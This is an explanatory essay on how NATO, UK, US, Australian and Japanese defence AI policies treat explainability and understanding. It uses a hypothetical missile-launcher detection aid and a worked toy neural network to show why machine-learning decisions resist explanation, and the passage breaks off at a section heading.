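# Explainability and Understanding in Defence AI Principles, and the Limits of Making Machine-Learning Decisions Understandable

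## The systems, the documents and the basic terms

Explainability, in armed forces' policies on artificial intelligence (AI), is the requirement that people be able to understand what an AI system does and, to some degree, why. NATO, the North Atlantic military alliance, made it part of one of its six principles for defence AI in 2021. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) contains a similar principle called Understanding. Under both principles, people should understand AI "appropriately". Both also cover machine learning, in which a computer derives a way of sorting things from examples instead of following rules written by engineers. The result is a long calculation that contains no written reasons. Whether anyone can understand such a calculation appropriately depends a good deal on who is asking and what they need to do with the answer.

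### Three systems under one set of principles

A decision-support system gives information or recommendations to a person, who then decides. For example, an analyst may have to find missile launchers in hours of drone footage of countryside, where a launcher under netting looks much like a lorry under netting. The system can go through the images first, drawing a box on the analyst's screen around anything that resembles a launcher and putting a score beside the box. The analyst checks each box and either reports a launcher or moves on.

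The same software could sit inside a weapon. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, adopts the definition of an autonomous weapon that the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense both use, a weapon that can select and engage targets without human intervention. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, show what changes when a model moves from one setting to the other. In their example, security services use a system that flags possible threats, and it flags an unarmed person. A human reviews the video, sees no weapon, and the mistake goes no further. Inside an autonomous weapon the identical mistake can become an attack, and if the weapon has flown beyond radio range, nobody can call it off. (The first half of the example does assume that the human really looks.)

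British policy does not rule out AI in weapons, but it requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that this may take the form of operating limits that people set beforehand, with no live supervision. Those people have to know in advance how the system will behave within the limits, because they cannot correct it flag by flag as someone supervising the launcher aid can.

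A tool that sorts applications to join the army is at the far end from both. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, observes that recruitment and similar office uses mainly raise questions of fairness, privacy and employment law, while systems that bear on the use of force must also satisfy international law and stricter military standards. A rejected applicant can also ask for an explanation, and may have a right to one. Because the people near a suspected launcher cannot ask, anyone who wants an explanation on their behalf has to be on the side that operates the system.

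The principles cover all three. NATO applies its list to every type of AI application, and the British list covers uses "from battlespace to back office". The single adverb "appropriately" has to apply across that whole range.

### How the launcher aid comes to exist

The model is the part of the aid that turns an image into a flag. *The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026) is a NATO-affiliated air power centre's guide for commanders and is not NATO policy. It describes how people make a model, and its military example, telling enemy tanks from friendly trucks in satellite pictures, is close to the case here.

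People first gather a large set of images and label each one "launcher" or "no launcher". They run the images through the model, which at the start gives more or less random answers. A training procedure compares each answer with the label and adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, to reduce the error slightly. The procedure repeats this a great many times. The model uses the parameters to calculate every output, but nobody picks their values individually or attaches a meaning to them. The engineers keep some labelled images out of training and use them afterwards to test the model.

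The output is what the finished model produces for a new image. For the launcher aid, this is a box, the word "launcher" and a score, with no reason given. An older style of AI, which the handbook calls symbolic, works from rules that experts write in words, so a reader can find the rule behind any result, but the launcher aid has no such rules.

The handbook also distinguishes frozen systems, whose parameters are fixed at the end of development, from adaptive ones, whose parameters keep changing in service. An adaptive launcher aid used in October may therefore differ from the version engineers tested in March. The handbook treats this as a trade-off, because adaptive systems can cope with new threats but are harder for commanders to predict and for testers to certify. The launcher aid discussed here is frozen, which makes it easier to predict and certify.

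### The two documents and their standing

NATO published its principles as part of its AI strategy. They are commitments by the alliance and its member states, and they do not change existing national or international obligations. They serve as a "baseline" for members, some of which already had their own principles.

The British statement appeared on 15 June 2022 alongside the country's Defence AI Strategy. *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), a government blog post of the same day, says that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a civilian government body, helped write the statement's ethical principles. The work took more than 18 months and drew on over a hundred experts. The five principles, like NATO's, add to existing law without replacing any of it.

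A policy statement on its own is only weakly binding. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is the directive that turns the principles into instructions for staff on every defence project that includes AI. According to its cover note, many of the supporting tools are still in development and the directive is in many ways an "aiming point". The Ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) still took the 2022 principles as the basis of policy and described the department's own implementation as being at "a formative stage".

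Armed forces have four main reasons for wanting systems they can understand. The first is control. An officer who does not know where the launcher aid does badly cannot tell when to switch it off or where not to use it. The second is responsibility. The UK Ministry of Defence holds that humans must always answer for the use of AI, and that the official who takes on a system should refuse it unless satisfied that he or she can exercise control in proportion to the risks. An official who does not understand the system could hardly be satisfied of that. The third is law. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law, and the ministry concedes that the difficulty of interpreting some AI systems makes testing and certification harder. The fourth is trust among the service personnel who must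 work with these systems, among allies, and among the public, whose consent the ministry fears losing.

These reasons require different kinds of knowledge. The officer needs to know the aid's limits to keep control, while an inquiry into a mistaken strike needs records. A sceptical member of the public will never see those records or the information about the aid's limits.

### Six terms that come apart

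"Transparency" is often used for all of this, but its meaning varies so much that six narrower terms are more useful. Marijan finds that some governments use it to mean releasing information about their testing, while others use it to mean making sure that their own commanders understand a system. *Transparency and Explainability*, the Alan Turing Institute's guidance for teams that build AI, uses the word for both knowing why a model behaved as it did and being able to justify how people designed and used it.

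| Term | Meaning | In the case of the launcher aid |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Making information about a system available, whether or not the recipient can make sense of it | The supplier hands over the parameters and the training images |
| Interpretability | The degree to which a person can follow how a model itself turns inputs into outputs | An engineer follows a flag back through the model and sees how it arose |
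| Explainability | The capacity to give a person an account, in terms that person can use, of why a system produced an output | The analyst learns that a long tube on a truck bed set off the flag |
| Traceability | The existence of records that let a reviewer reconstruct how people built, tested and used a system | An investigator finds out which version ran that day and who had approved it |
| Predictability | The degree to which a person can say in advance what a system will do in given conditions | The analyst expects false flags over timber yards |
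| Understanding | The UK principle that the relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs | Everyone who builds, uses or answers for the aid knows enough for that role |

Of these terms, writers most often confuse interpretability and explainability. Marijan describes an explanation as aiming for a clear account rather than capturing every calculation, so it may leave things out, and it may come from somewhere other than the model's own workings. Unlike the other five terms, understanding refers to a state of people. *The UK's AI Principles*, a teaching card made with the ministry's science laboratory, lists developers, operators and decision-makers among those who need it.

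If the supplier of the launcher aid published every parameter, disclosure would be complete but would bring almost no interpretability. Anyone could download the file, run the model and copy it, but a reader who opened the file to learn why the aid had flagged a particular lorry would find only columns of numbers.

Suppose an air-defence system works by a single rule: alert if an object's speed exceeds a limit. The limit is secret because an enemy who knew it would fly just below it. Anyone with clearance can understand the rule in a few seconds, but nobody else can read it, so it is intelligible but undisclosed. Wood notes that real close-in weapon systems, the last defence against incoming missiles, judge threats mainly by speed and heading.

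A lottery machine shows that people can understand a mechanism without being able to predict each result. A blower tosses numbered balls around a drum until one drops into a tube. Although a child can follow how this works, nobody can predict which ball will come next. People can predict only that, over many draws, each ball will turn up about equally often.

The reverse case is a user who has worked with a sealed device for years and knows that it trips in damp weather and gives a false reading when cold, but cannot explain why. Wood thinks much of responsible military use looks like this, and compares advanced AI systems to animals in combat roles. A dog handler can tell when the dog will give a reliable alert without any theory of smell. The comparison is fair within the handler's experience. In a place unlike any where the two have worked, the handler has less experience to rely on, and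 some knowledge of why the dog's alerts are reliable might help.

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, treats predictability and understandability as separate requirements for military AI. A system should do what people expect, and people should be able to understand the reasons for its behaviour. A lottery machine, for example, is not predictable, and a sealed device whose workings are hidden is not understandable.

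Complete records may not explain a decision. The ministry might have every version, training image, test result and signature for the launcher aid on file and still not know why the aid flagged that lorry. The Alan Turing Institute distinguishes explanations of a process, which show that people followed good practice, from explanations of an outcome, which give the reasoning behind one result. A buyer who writes only "transparent" into a contract could receive either kind of explanation, or just the file of numbers.

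### Where opacity comes from

A system is opaque when people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Such a system is commonly called a "black box". In 2016 the American researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, which *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on AI in medicine, explains clearly. Developers may conceal how a system works. The person looking at it may lack the technical training to follow it. Or the model's workings may themselves be too complex to follow, because the way machine learning handles very many quantities at once does not match what Burrell called "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

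The scheme is useful in practice because each kind of opacity needs its own remedy. Lepri, Staiano and colleagues (2016) matched a remedy to each in *The Tyranny of Data?*. According to *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*, regulation and education can reduce the first two kinds, while the third is inherent to machine learning.

When a system is opaque because its workings are secret, the remedy is to disclose them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a fairly simple statistical model that American courts use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. When a case about it reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court, the judges could not verify its method because the method was a trade secret. A reviewer with statistical training could have assessed it, given access. For the launcher aid, the remedy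 is a contract that lets the ministry's engineers inspect what the supplier would prefer to keep secret.

People who lack the training to understand a system can be trained, or a colleague can explain it to them. Under JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence makes a named person in each of its major organisations responsible for ensuring that staff who work with AI have suitable qualifications and experience. When a supplier keeps details of a system secret, an analyst needs both access to those details and enough statistical training to understand them.

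Neither of them does much about the third source. Wood and Rebera point out that people who are competent to follow a model in principle may be unable to do so in practice, because it has too many parameters and connections to work through. Where developers retrain a system every few weeks or months, a new version may also replace the old one before any review is complete. Wood and Rebera further argue that nearly all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in principle, because the machine has set part of its own program and people may not know which parts came from where. This claim is less secure, because although nobody starts out knowing what is in a program that nobody wrote, people may still come to understand it, as they have many other things that nobody wrote. The third source remains a problem even if these systems are opaque only in practice.

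*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) divides opacity differently from Burrell. It distinguishes a "shallow" kind that comes from power structures, a "standard" kind that comes from the method of processing, and a "deep" kind that concerns what information the data contain and what new methods or further data might reveal in them. Deep opacity has no counterpart in Burrell's division and matters most for privacy. Her division is more useful to someone buying a launcher aid, because it shows whom to call in.

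The ministry will probably meet all three sources in the same purchase. Lawyers can deal with the supplier's secrecy, and instructors can train the analysts. That leaves the model itself. The ministry can buy a simpler one that people can read, use a method that produces an account of the model's outputs afterwards, or rely on evidence of how the model behaves.

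## How NATO and the UK Ministry of Defence phrase explainability and understanding

A defence ministry's AI principles may not settle whether it should choose a readable model, explanations produced afterwards or evidence from tests. NATO's principle on the subject is two sentences long, and the British one fills most of a page. Both qualify their requirements with the adverb "appropriately", but their grammar differs, which affects what a project team has to show.

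### NATO's principle is about the application

Under the heading "Explainability and Traceability", NATO and its members commit to AI applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent". The text below the heading does not use the words "explain" or "trace", so readers have to work out whether "understandable" stands for explainability and "transparent" for traceability, or whether NATO meant something else.

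The sentence is about applications and does not specify who should understand them. An application can be understandable even if no one has yet understood it, just as a letter in Finnish is legible to anyone who reads Finnish, even if nobody reads it. A clear and accurate manual for the launcher aid would therefore count in the aid's favour even if no analyst had opened it.

NATO then lists some means: "review methodologies, sources, and procedures", along with verification, assessment and validation by NATO or its members. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. All of these are activities or records that surround the application, and even complete records may not explain an individual output. The word "including" leaves the list open, so a team may add explanations of individual outputs, but the wording does not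 require them. In practice, a team would demonstrate that its application is understandable mainly by showing that it followed a sound process.

This approach has some merit, because NATO has about thirty members, and one member's officials can check another's test reports much more easily than they can check what its analysts know. Other principles also cover some of what people want from explainability. Reliability requires an application to have "explicit, well-defined use cases" and to be tested within them. Governability requires that people be able to detect unintended consequences and switch off a misbehaving system. An officer who wants to know where the launcher aid performs badly may get more from those two principles than from the explainability principle.

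### The American principle and its standing in 2026

NATO's wording probably derives from the five ethical principles for AI that the US Department of Defense adopted in February 2020. One of these, "traceable", requires the department to develop and deploy AI so that the relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation. The means include transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, design procedures and documentation. NATO's "methodologies, sources, and procedures" follow the same order, and NATO acknowledges that it drew on its members' approaches. However, NATO's wording does not mention the personnel who should understand the technology.

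The American traceability principle is only partly about keeping records. Its first half is close to what the British call Understanding.

It has become harder to tell whether it still stands. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration now calls the Department of Defense, issued a new AI strategy in a memorandum to its senior leaders. Defense One (2026) reported that a section on "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'" included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". A passage quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader* rules out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and calls for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave officials 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a main criterion in buying AI. These demands concern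 the content of a model's answers and what its supplier may forbid, so a model could meet them all without its users knowing how far to rely on it.

The ethical principles seem to have survived the January strategy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, took that strategy into account and still described the department's Responsible AI approach as the way it implements the principles, which suggests that "traceable" remains policy. In practice, however, the auditors found that the office in charge of Responsible AI had problems with staffing and with coordination across the department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) highlighted officials' admission in the audit that projects do not always follow the guidelines closely.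 The American example is close to the case here because the department's long-running Maven project, much like the launcher aid, detects objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to them.

### What NATO added after 2021

NATO set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, with one nominee from each member state, to turn its six principles into something project teams can use. One of the board's main tasks is to develop a certification standard, which NATO describes as "a process standard". Such a standard certifies how a team worked, for example whether it recorded where its training images came from, but not whether the analysts understand the result.

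Owners of AI projects inside NATO's organisation periodically assess themselves against the principles, and they will have to comply with the standard once the board issues it. In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence still described the standard as under development. Everything the board produces is voluntary for the armed forces of member states, which own most of the alliance's weapons and sensors. NATO has also told the board not to raise "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly.

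NATO's revised AI strategy of 2024 kept the principles unchanged and focused on how to apply them. NATO wanted more standards, assessment templates and review processes, and the beginnings of an alliance-wide AI testing system built on a network of affiliated test centres. It expects these centres to be able to determine whether people can use an application safely and in line with the principles.

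Reliability is fairly straightforward to test. A test centre can run the launcher aid on images whose contents it knows and count the mistakes. It is harder to devise a test for explainability, because the staff would first need to know who is supposed to understand the aid and how well, and NATO's wording specifies neither. An assessment template could supply these details by requiring each project team to state who its users are and what they need to know, which would bring NATO's principle closer to the British one.

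### The British principle is about people

The UK Ministry of Defence requires that AI systems "and their outputs" be "appropriately understood by relevant individuals". This means that people must actually understand them, so providing a manual that nobody reads does not meet the requirement.

Understanding in this sense is a relation between a person and a system, so the same model can meet the principle with one user and not with another, and a certificate attached to the model could not record whether the principle is met. For example, an analyst who has used the launcher aid over farmland for months knows that it mistakes timber lorries for launchers, but a colleague who has just transferred from watching shipping does not. The model is the same on both shifts, but the principle is met on one and perhaps not on the other. The experienced analyst's understanding can also become less adequate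 if the unit moves to a desert, where knowing about timber lorries is of little use.

The ministry can therefore fix a failure of understanding by improving the system, perhaps with a better display, or by training the person or giving the job to someone else. The British text provides for both approaches, since it calls for staff who are "suitably trained and competent" and for mechanisms of understanding as "an explicit part of system design". Training will often be cheaper, but no course can teach why the aid flagged a particular lorry if the instructors do not know either.

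The ministry's text is only partly relational. It later bases people's understanding on "technically understandable systems", and being understandable is a property of the system, of the kind NATO describes. Together, the ministry's two phrases require a system that people can understand and people who do understand it, which is more than NATO asks, at least on paper.

The ministry ties the level of understanding these people need to "the knowledge required to act ethically in a given role". Its examples include the general strengths and limits of AI, the system's purpose, when not to use it, how well it performs and how it may fail. These are facts about the system in general, not reasons for a particular output, although the principle's opening sentence also covers outputs. Under its separate principle of Reliability, the ministry refers back to Understanding as knowing a system's "performance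 and parameters". Parameters here are the limits within which a system should work, not the numbers inside a model. So an analyst who knows how often the aid's flags are wrong over this sort of terrain may already understand its outputs in the ministry's sense, without knowing what in the image triggered any of them.

The ministry then acknowledges that the "black box" nature of some machine learning makes it "difficult to fully explain", and says that it must instead be able to audit "either the systems or their outputs". To audit the launcher aid as a system, a team might examine its design, its training images and perhaps its parameters. To audit its outputs, the team might check how many of a thousand flags were launchers, and review a sample of the images that the aid did not flag. The word "or" allows a project to audit only the outputs, which requires no access to the inside of the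 model. Such an audit produces real evidence, but only about images like those in the sample.

The audit has to go far enough to satisfy the people who are "duly and formally responsible and accountable". This is useful because a particular official can be blamed later, but an official who asks few questions is easy to satisfy.

Finally, the ministry calls absolute transparency about the workings of each system "neither desirable nor practicable", but gives no argument for either claim. The reasons not to want it are mostly reasons for secrecy, which raise their own problems with suppliers and allies. Whether it is practicable depends on what transparency means. Handing over the launcher aid's parameters would be easy, but literal transparency, where someone can inspect each step and see from the steps why the system produced its output, may be impossible. The ministry makes a narrower promise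 that what its systems do, how it intends to use them and how it ensures good outcomes "should be as transparent as possible" within the limits of national security. This does not cover how the systems work internally.

### JSP 936 turns to testing

In 2022 the UK Ministry of Defence found some systems difficult to explain "fully". Its directive of November 2024, JSP 936, goes further. In paragraph 60 the ministry acknowledges that it can be "difficult or impossible" to explain an individual decision in terms that people can understand. The preceding paragraph states that understanding comes from transparency and explainability combined, so for many systems one of the two sources is in doubt.

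The ministry says that designers and operators may have a "deep understanding" of how machine-learning systems learn and how they use their parameters to reach decisions. This is plausible for designers but less so for operators. The launcher aid's operators, for example, are specialists in reading imagery and may never have trained a model.

The ministry argues that even if people cannot explain a particular operation of a system, they can measure how well the system performs and estimate the overall risk of using it. They can therefore judge whether it is effective and safe, and whether its benefits justify its risks. The ministry writes that "what matters" is "the effectiveness and performance of these systems", which makes testing critically important.

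The argument works for the person deciding whether to adopt the launcher aid, because that decision is about the aid as a whole. The analyst, however, has to judge one box on one image. If tests show that nine flags in ten are correct, the analyst has a useful starting point, but the figure is the same for a correct flag and an incorrect one. The score beside the box may help to tell them apart, provided that flags with higher scores are more often correct. In effect, paragraph 60 keeps the part of the principle about systems and gives up much of the part about outputs. How far testing can replace explanation depends on what tests can establish, which paragraph 60 does not discuss.

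### What the directive makes compulsory

JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended good practice, which staff are to consider and apply "as far as possible in the relevant context". Its paragraphs on understanding contain both terms.

| What a project team has to do | Force | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the groups that deal with the AI and analyse what level of understanding each requires | Must | 61 |
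| Fit explanations to the needs of each group | Should | 62 |
| Put mechanisms in place that give each group a suitable level of understanding | Should | 63 |
| Take security, privacy and intellectual property into account when giving people insight | Must | 64 |
| Find another route to sufficient understanding where full visibility is impossible | Should | 64 |
| Understand how the AI behaves together with other systems | Should | 65 |
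| Supply each model with the information people need to weigh the risks of using it | Must | 165 |
| Include the model's assumptions, known errors and weaknesses in that information | Should | 165 |
| Design models for "context appropriate interpretability" | Should | 167 |

The directive therefore requires a team to find out what each group needs to understand, but only recommends meeting that need. Similarly, paragraph 64 requires teams to consider the reasons for withholding information, but treats making up for the missing information only as good practice.

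In paragraph 167, the ministry comes closest to asking for an explanation of individual outputs. It says that models should be transparent, come with appropriate explanations of their output and give measures of uncertainty that the various groups can understand. For the launcher aid, this might mean highlighting the part of the image that triggered a flag and giving a score whose meaning the analyst knows. A team that delivered only the box, the word "launcher" and an unexplained number would fall short of the recommendation but would not break any compulsory rule in that paragraph.

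"Should" is stronger than "may" here, since staff who ignored paragraph 167 for no reason would be departing from policy. JSP 936 also reproduces the five principles of 2022 word for word, including the requirement that systems "must be appropriately understood", with mechanisms for this in their design. That is in tension with paragraph 63, which says teams "should" provide such mechanisms. Probably the best way to reconcile the two is to read them as requiring appropriate understanding but letting teams choose how to achieve it. How much the policy demands then depends on what counts as appropriate.

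The firmest requirements concern limits and evidence. A team must define the operational design domain, meaning the conditions of use for which the system was designed and in which it has performed acceptably. The team must tell operators and the owners of the risk what those conditions are, set performance targets, and show that the system meets them with a level of confidence that matches the risk. If the makers of the launcher aid do all this, the analyst will know where not to trust it, which is valuable, but will still be far from knowing why it produced a given flag.

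In paragraphs 17 and 18, the ministry recognises that some AI may be unable to comply with parts of the directive, and it lets teams adapt the requirements to the case, which it calls tailoring. A team that does so must assess and manage the added risk. Neither paragraph exempts any requirement from tailoring, so teams can adapt even a "must". But the ministry justifies tailoring by the nature of AI, so a team could hardly use it to avoid a task that is merely tedious, such as listing who works with the launcher aid. Tailoring is more useful where the technology itself is the obstacle, but in those cases, as with interpretability, the directive often uses only "should" anyway.

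### Who judges what is appropriate

NATO does not name a judge of compliance with its AI principles. Under the review board's arrangements, the owners of NATO projects assess their own compliance, at least at first, and member states follow their own procedures.

The British arrangements are more developed. Each major organisation in the ministry has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that its projects have suitable assurance. Every use of AI receives an ethical risk rating. The organisation can itself approve uses it rates minor or moderate, while defence-wide committees oversee those rated major. Severe and critical ones go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally to ministers. The rating used for approval reflects the risk that remains when all controls work as intended. One likely control on the launcher aid is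 an analyst who understands it well enough to catch its mistakes. A team that assumes this understanding without checking it can therefore give the aid a lower rating and get it approved at a lower level.

Critics could argue that "appropriately" has no content. The UK Ministry of Defence defines the required level of understanding as one "sufficient for their responsible development and use", but responsible use presumably includes understanding what one is using, so the definition is circular. A team can also lower the standard to fit its product. If nobody can find out why the aid flagged a lorry, the team can conclude that the analyst never needed to know, and the team works for the organisation that wants the aid. The ministry offers no list of systems that would fail. It accepts that some concepts might be "fundamentally and intrinsically incapable" of safe and ethical delivery, but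 thinks it much more likely that a concept can pass if teams follow the directive.

One argument for flexible wording is that defence AI has many different uses. A rule that users must be able to state the reason for every output would probably rule out the launcher aid. It would be pointless for a system that defends a ship against hypersonic missiles, one of the ministry's own examples, because no one could read the reason in time. A rule lenient enough for both would be too weak for a tool that sorts job applicants, who may be entitled to reasons. Lawyers have long worked with flexible terms. Drivers owe other people "reasonable" care, and the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to take "feasible" precautions. Few people think these duties are meaningless because what they require varies with the situation.

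Systems can also fail under JSP 936. The ministry lists excessive complexity and unpredictable behaviour among the things that make AI hard to assure, and says that in some applications they will "simply present too much risk", in which case staff must not adopt AI. Before anyone reuses a model, the owner of the risk must also be satisfied that they have enough information to understand it, which should include the model's known errors and weaknesses. If the supplier of the launcher aid refused to reveal those weaknesses, the owner could hardly be satisfied, and the ministry could not properly accept the aid for a new role. The aid would fail because information was missing, so an equally opaque aid could still pass if its documentation were complete.

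The comparison with law only partly supports the case for flexibility. Courts decide publicly what is reasonable and give reasons that later courts build on, which gives a vague word a clearer meaning. The ministry's decisions about appropriate understanding, however, go up an internal chain, with an annual assurance statement to the second permanent secretary. The ministry tells its staff to communicate the evidence for ethical development and use, but they need only do so "appropriately".

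A team should be able to find that an aid falls short, which is more likely if it writes down what the analyst needs to know before it finds out what the aid can provide, because an aid will almost always pass against a list written afterwards. JSP 936 contains most of what a team needs to work in that order. It makes the analysis of needs compulsory, and it requires organisations to consider the principles as early as practicable and to carry out an ethical risk assessment at the outset. But it does not tell teams to fix the required level of understanding first and hold the system to it, so a team could interpret "appropriately" to require very little instead of giving it a definite meaning for its project.

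### Australia and Japan use other qualifiers

Australia's principle omits the adverb "appropriately". In the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), the principle headed "Explainable" requires that the "function and relationship between inputs and outputs" of AI be traceable and that the technology accommodate human-machine interaction in a meaningful way.

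This sounds stricter than the British version, but how strict it is depends on what one has to trace. If one only has to establish which image led to which flag, a simple log is enough, and the launcher aid passes easily. If one has to follow how the image led to the flag, hardly any large machine-learning system could comply. The first reading seems more likely, because the department evidently intends to use such systems. In that case, dropping "appropriately" has only moved the vagueness to another word.

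The Australian Department of Defence provides flexibility through a separate requirement that controls be proportionate to risk. It is also more specific than NATO about responsibility. An identifiable "Accountable Officer" must document and accept each technology's risks and limits, and must communicate them before handing the technology to the next such officer. That duty would be easy to check, and it ensures that someone has acknowledged the launcher aid's limits in writing, but it doesn't ensure that the analysts know them.

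Japan's Defense Ministry published a new Defense AI Vision in November 2026. The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry's new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026) reports that it makes humans bear "ultimate command and responsibility", whereas the earlier policy said only that human involvement must be ensured. 日本時事新聞's Japanese news article *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」 完全自律型の致死性兵器は「開発の意図ない」* (2026) reports that people must later be able to trace the data and processing that influenced a judgement, as far as is technically possible and reasonable.

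The British qualifier, "appropriately", bases the standard on what a person needs, while the Japanese qualifier, "technically possible", bases it on what the machine allows. A system too opaque for its task should therefore fail the British principle, but the same opacity can excuse it under the Japanese one, although "reasonable" may limit this a little.

Japan asks for more when AI makes suggestions to commanders. The ministry wants them to be able to see, as far as possible, each suggestion's assumptions, the information it used, how certain it is and its limits. The British examples of understanding don't cover individual suggestions. 日本時事新聞 also reports that users and supervisors are to be trained against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it, and are to compare AI suggestions with other information and their own expertise. An analyst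 using the launcher aid could compare its suggestion with the vehicle's tracks or earlier footage of the same road, without any insight into the model.

### The British policy refresh

The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that on 3 December 2025 the head of the ministry's AI policy unit presented "emerging thinking" about a refresh of its policy. The reasons were the speed of technical change since 2022, including the release of ChatGPT, and the government's Strategic Defence Review. The ministry saw a chance to reaffirm its ethical principles and strengthen the policy around them. It was still collecting advice at that point, and the minutes contain neither a new text for the Understanding principle nor a publication date. Separately, the ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, which made the first review due by November 2026.

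Several of the panel's suggestions concern understanding. Members wanted the ministry to define "AI Assurance" and "Responsible AI", and to explain what its AI products can and cannot do. They asked for more emphasis on ways for a human to disagree with the machine. In a discussion of decision-support systems, someone proposed that future doctrine look at how to record when different AI systems inform many smaller actions, and how people checked them. For instance, a final report of a launcher might rest on one system that chose where to send the drone and another that flagged the vehicle.

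The panel also suggested case studies of how projects had applied the principles, including the trade-offs and who made the decisions. If the ministry published case studies of systems that failed because people did not understand them well enough, project teams would have precedents for what does not count as "appropriately" understood.

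## Why a decision made of many small calculations cannot simply be read

The UK Ministry of Defence admits that some individual decisions may be impossible to explain. An engineer with access to the launcher aid could print the complete, exact calculation behind a flag, but the printout would not explain the flag. A model with nine parameters, small enough to work through with pencil and paper, illustrates why, and how much of the difficulty comes from size.

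### Nine parameters worked by hand

Suppose that a toy version of the launcher aid receives two measurements instead of an image: an object's heat and its length, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The toy is a neural network, the type of model behind most image recognition. In such a network, simple units multiply their inputs by parameters, add up the results and pass on a number. The toy has two units, A and B, and a final sum that combines them into a score. Each unit replaces a negative result with zero, which is the meaning of "max(0, …)" here. For an object with heat 0.8 and length 0.5, the whole calculation is:

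- Unit A: max(0, 2 × 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.4) = 0.7
- Unit B: max(0, −0.8 + 2 × 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.3
- Score: 1.5 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.25

The toy model flags anything that scores above zero, so it flags this object. If the heat is 0.6 and the length stays the same, unit A gives 0.3, unit B gives 0.5, and the score is −0.75, so the model does not flag it.

Every step is visible, but none of the nine parameters means "launcher", or even "hot" or "long". The parameters of unit A (2, −1 and −0.4) have no fixed meaning, because doubling all three and halving the 1.5 in the final sum would leave every object's score unchanged.

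A little algebra shows how the toy separates objects. An extra 0.1 of heat adds 0.3 to the score through unit A and 0.2 through unit B, or 0.5 in total. An extra 0.1 of length lowers the score by 0.55. So, while both units are above zero, the toy flags an object if 5 × heat is greater than 5.5 × length + 1. This rule favours hot, short objects, which is strange because missile launchers tend to be long. An engineer who had done the algebra would want to look at the training data.

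The formula changes when a unit drops to zero. If A is at zero, the toy never flags anything. If only B is at zero, it flags an object when 3 × heat is greater than 1.5 × length + 0.8. Since A and B can each be at zero or above it, a complete account has to cover four combinations. Each extra unit can double that number, and a network with 20 units and at least 20 inputs can have more than a million combinations.

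With some effort, then, the toy has literal transparency, because four combinations are few enough to work through.

### Four billion steps for one picture

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes a family of image networks with between 18 and 152 layers of units. The 50-layer version classifies a picture 224 pixels square in 3.8 billion steps, each consisting of one multiplication and one addition. The documentation of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, gives 25,557,032 parameters and 4.09 billion steps for its own version. OpenVINO's *resnet-50-pytorch* lists 8.2 billion operations for the same network, apparently because it counts multiplications and additions separately.

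Reading 4 billion steps at one a second, day and night, would take a person about 127 years. These networks only sort photographs into a thousand categories, such as "goldfish" and "great white shark". An aid that drew boxes on full-size drone images would probably need more steps.

Language models are much larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token (a word or piece of a word). If each active parameter accounts for roughly one step, a person reading one step per second would need about 3,300 years per token. The active parameters also change from token to token, because the model selects only 16 of its 896 groups of parameters, called experts, for each token. All of the parameters are disclosed, since developers can download the whole model, as Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*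 reported in July 2026.

| Calculation | Multiply-and-add steps | Reading time at one step a second |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-parameter toy, one object | 6 | 6 seconds |
| 18-layer image network, one picture | 1.8 billion | 57 years |
| 50-layer image network, one picture | 3.8 to 4.1 billion | 120 to 130 years |
| 152-layer image network, one picture | 11.3 billion | 358 years |
| Kimi K3, one token | About 104 billion | About 3,300 years |

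### The argument from scale

Figures like these suggest an argument that nobody can read a large model's decision:

1. A person can follow only a fairly short account of why something happened.
2. The calculation behind one output has far too many steps for that.
3. No single step contains a reason, because training adjusted the parameters to reduce error and kept no record of any grounds.
4. Whatever the model has learned about launchers lies across many parameters, so no small group of steps contains the reason either.
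5. Therefore nobody can follow a full account of the output, and any account short enough to follow leaves something out.

The conclusion is broadly right for the launcher aid, but it depends less on the number of steps than the reading times suggest, and it rules out less than it seems to.

### How much a person can follow

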